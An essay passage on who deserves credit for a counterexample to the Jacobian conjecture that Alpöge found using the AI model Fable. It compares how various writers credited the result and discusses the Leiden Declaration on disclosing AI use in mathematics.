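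Alpöge's map came without a paper or a list of authors, so everyone who mentions it has had to choose how to credit it. Some writers credit only Alpöge, while the blog The Algorithmic Bridge credits only Fable.

| Source | Who found the map or disproved the conjecture |
|---|---|
| Gao | Alpöge "refuted" the conjecture |
| De Bondt | Alpöge, by "constructing" a counterexample |
| Monash Lens | Alpöge, using Fable |
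| The Next Web | Alpöge and Fable "together" |
| Ramos and colleagues | Alpöge announced the map, Mathew prompted the question and Fable did "work leading to the map" |
| Tao | No person named; shown "using the Fable AI" |
| Anthropic | Claude, with help from a prompt |
| The Algorithmic Bridge | "Fable working alone" |

We can learn little from these differences about what happened in July. Apart from Anthropic, none of the writers shows any sign of knowing more than Alpöge had made public. Their wording mostly reflects what each needed to say.

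Mathematicians who write follow-up papers need a name for the example and a person to cite, and Alpöge published it. De Bondt puts "Alpöge's counterexample" in his title, and *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* has a section named after Alpöge. This is ordinary practice and need not involve a judgement about who had the idea. Van den Essen, who did not know how the map was found, also writes that Alpöge found it.

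Journalists often credit the model in the headline and the mathematician further down. Smithsonian Magazine's headline is "A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea", but the article says Alpöge found the function using Fable. Roytburg writes that "an AI model resolved a problem" and later refers to Alpöge's result. A later Smithsonian Magazine article, about a dispute over credit for work on the Navier-Stokes equations, says Alpöge used a model to disprove the conjecture.

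Anthropic does know more, and in its footnote it credits Claude with disproving the conjecture and treats the prompt as help. This is the best evidence that the model did the main work, but the footnote is one sentence long, and Anthropic sells the model. In the same post, Anthropic names the four employees involved in the result on the Riemann zeta function and thanks two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, for checking the paper. It gives no such list for the Jacobian map.

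### The case for crediting Alpöge

Kevin Buzzard made an argument that supports crediting whoever chose the problem. He told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that mathematicians name great problems after the people who posed them, not the people who settled them. On this view, asking the right question is the part that takes a brilliant mathematician.

But Kraus and Keller posed this question, Smale put it on a famous list, and Alpöge credits Mathew in his post with bringing it up. Choosing a well-known open problem takes less judgement than inventing one. Alpöge may still have made a valuable choice if he decided to look for a counterexample instead of a proof, or to look in three variables. Specialists had published reasons for both choices, but he hasn't said whether he made them or left them to Fable.

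Others point to Alpöge's expertise. *The tool is not the author* lists his degrees and prizes and concludes that he knew from his training where to direct Fable. The most recent paper on his web page is about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Another gives a procedure for finding all whole-number or rational solutions of a polynomial equation in two variables, if certain conjectures are true.

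Work like this may be what Roytburg meant by Alpöge's decade of using algorithms. It involves polynomials and algorithms, but solving a given equation is a different task from finding three polynomials whose Jacobian determinant is constant. Alpöge's background would have helped him understand and judge Fable's suggestions, but it doesn't show that he knew where to look for a counterexample.

His web page also gives his role at Anthropic as "pt&rl", apparently short for pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages in building a language model. If so, he may have helped to make Fable or the models it was developed from. He would share credit for that work with many colleagues, separately from any credit for the July session. He would also know a lot about getting good work out of such a model, which could have mattered more than knowledge of the conjecture.

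The argument from prompting is hard to test because the prompt is secret. If the prompt contained little besides encouragement, as in the zeta run, whoever wrote it would deserve some credit, but not for the idea behind the map.

Finally, *the tool is not the author* credits Alpöge with recognising the polynomials that mattered, and argues that without him Fable would keep producing polynomials that meant nothing. This is the weakest argument for him, because a short program can test whether a map is a counterexample. Recognising an unexpected theorem is harder, yet a Claude model seems to have done so in the zeta run. According to Anthropic, the model volunteered to write up its result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

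Some models rejected the finished map when people showed it to them, so Alpöge may have made a difference by insisting on a calculation. He also put his name to the claim in a field known for false proofs. That took some courage, although the risk was small because anyone can repeat the check in seconds.

### The case for crediting Fable

The main argument for crediting the model is that it produced the map. Alpöge thanks it for working, Anthropic says that Claude disproved the conjecture, and nobody with knowledge of the session has said otherwise.

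Fable may have produced the map with more or less direction from Alpöge. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using a computer that checked far more cases than they could by hand. Mathematicians credit them and not the computer, because they worked out which cases to check and how. If Alpöge told Fable to assume the scaling symmetry and solve for the coefficients, his role was similar to theirs.

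The comparison fails if Fable chose the symmetry itself or thought of splitting cubics into factors. The model would then have supplied the step that made the problem manageable, and Alpöge's part would be closer to that of someone who gives a colleague a problem and encourages them to keep trying. Who supplied that step matters more for the credit than how many polynomials Fable tested, but that information is in neither the post nor Anthropic's footnote.

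The Algorithmic Bridge states without evidence that Fable worked alone. According to Anthropic's footnote, a prompt helped, which counts against the strongest version of that claim, but it is plausible that Fable had no mathematical help. The same blog describes another result from July, in which OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. The prompt told the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up, and it returned a proof after one hour.

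Aaron Lou's run with Codex also suggests that a model could reach the map without Alpöge, though Lou could already have known that the conjecture was false. This supports crediting AI systems in general more than crediting Fable in particular. An older model might also have found the map if someone had asked. As Epoch AI points out, announcements like this don't compare models on the same problem, so they don't show when models first became able to solve it or whether some current models are better at it than others.

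A third view, between these two, is that the mathematician and the model were partners. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, says in the company's article that AI has become "a really powerful research partner" and that mathematics is turning into a team sport. This may describe much current work well, including Alpöge's later work on the Riemann hypothesis, but for the Jacobian map it is as much a guess as the other two views.

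### Mathew's missing story

Mathew, whom Alpöge thanked first, was not satisfied with the result. He wanted a story to go with it, and he complained to Roytburg that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, made a similar point in an interview that Smithsonian Magazine quotes. He said people want to learn something from an answer, and asked whether anyone would care if Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet that said cancer can be cured.

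If mathematicians value understanding above the answer itself, some of the credit should go to the people who explained the map, such as Andy Jiang, Speyer, Tao and van Dobben de Bruyn. Buzzard told Roytburg that a person who truly understands a result can rebuild it from its main idea. Van den Essen's elementary derivation comes close to this standard, though he already knew the result he was working towards.

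The complaint is also weaker now that there is a good explanation of the map, one version of which Jiang found with AI. Mathew and Blumberg were reacting in the first days, when most people had seen little more than the formulas. Fable may even have found the map through such an explanation, which Alpöge then left out of his short post. If so, the missing "why" would be a fault of the announcement rather than the model.

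Mathew also called the change "very unsettling", especially for junior mathematicians. They have the most to lose if credit becomes unclear, because hiring committees judge them largely by the results credited to them.

### The Leiden Declaration

Seven weeks before the post, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) recommended what mathematicians should disclose and whom they should credit when they use AI. A working group of 16 researchers, which grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, spent eight months on the text. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. Bartosz Naskręcki, a member of the group, later cautioned that the Jacobian result did not come from a one-line prompt.

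The group asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and other software in a separate section of each paper. It says human authors should keep sole responsibility for correctness and for citing earlier work. Because AI models often fail to cite the work they draw on, authors should actively look for those sources, and say so if they can't find them. The group also wants results to appear in peer-reviewed publications, with blog posts and press releases only as supplements.

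Alpöge's post meets few of these requests. He disclosed which model he used, but not how he used it. He cited no earlier mathematics and didn't say whether he had looked for any. An older example such as Vitushkin's may or may not have contributed, and under the Declaration Alpöge would have to find out or say that he couldn't.

Alper and colleagues object to informal announcements partly because they often lack the information needed for scientific evaluation. The post contains everything a reader needs to check the mathematics, so this objection applies much more to conclusions about Fable's ability. The group warns against using particular mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning ability of commercial products, and the counterexample is a poor measure of Fable's without the prompt and the number of failed attempts.

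The Declaration states that only people, not automated systems, can receive credit for a result or bear responsibility for it. Alpöge's thanks to Fable don't clearly break this rule, because thanking a program doesn't make it an author. Anthropic's statement that Claude disproved the conjecture fits the rule less well.

The rule also doesn't imply that all the credit belongs to Alpöge. The group's reason for the rule is that AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result" but does not replace it. That labour includes the work of everyone whose mathematics Fable learned from, and nobody could now identify most of those people.

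If the rule is that credit always goes to people, readers can no longer tell from the credit who had the idea. "Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture" would be the correct wording whether he designed the whole search or typed one encouraging sentence. Readers would have to rely on the disclosure to learn which it was, and in this case there is hardly any disclosure.

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff credit their system with generating the mathematical arguments. They say that they helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness. This tells readers more than crediting only people would, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a commercial reason to give its model the larger share of the credit.

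Something similar happened in August, when Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that one can describe it consistently with complex numbers. Quanta Magazine credited a large language model with finding the structure. Alpöge had written the paper using Claude, and when Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", Alpöge accepted the blame.

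### Disclosure in the papers that followed

Several people who wrote about the map have disclosed more about their own use of AI than Alpöge did about his. In a footnote on his first page, Gao explains what he, Fable and Codex each contributed. He says that the main idea was his and that Codex helped with the results showing his examples are new, but not which proofs Fable wrote or how much he had to correct. His abstract and introduction credit Alpöge with the original counterexample and don't mention Fable's part in finding it.

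Van Dobben de Bruyn states in his acknowledgements that he used no AI for his paper, or for the two blog posts and the expository paper that led up to it. A complete denial is easier to write than an accurate division of labour, and less ambiguous. But it covers only his own work. He began from Alpöge's map and Jiang's explanation, and he notes in his introduction that both were "found using AI".

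Readers have to take both statements on trust, as they do most accounts of how someone reached a result. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* gives the fullest statement. It records what information each model had when it found its example, and says that ChatGPT helped edit the draft and that the human author bears full responsibility for every claim.

Mathematicians sometimes also give this kind of detail about one another. De Bondt had turned Alpöge's map into a counterexample of degree 3 in 14 variables when he learned that Roy van Rijn had needed only 12. He writes that he did not study van Rijn's construction, but that he knew what form to look for once he knew the number 12. He then found a 12-variable example that was essentially the same as van Rijn's, and said so. Readers can see what he knew in advance and what he worked out himself, and they would need to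 know the same about Alpöge and Fable.
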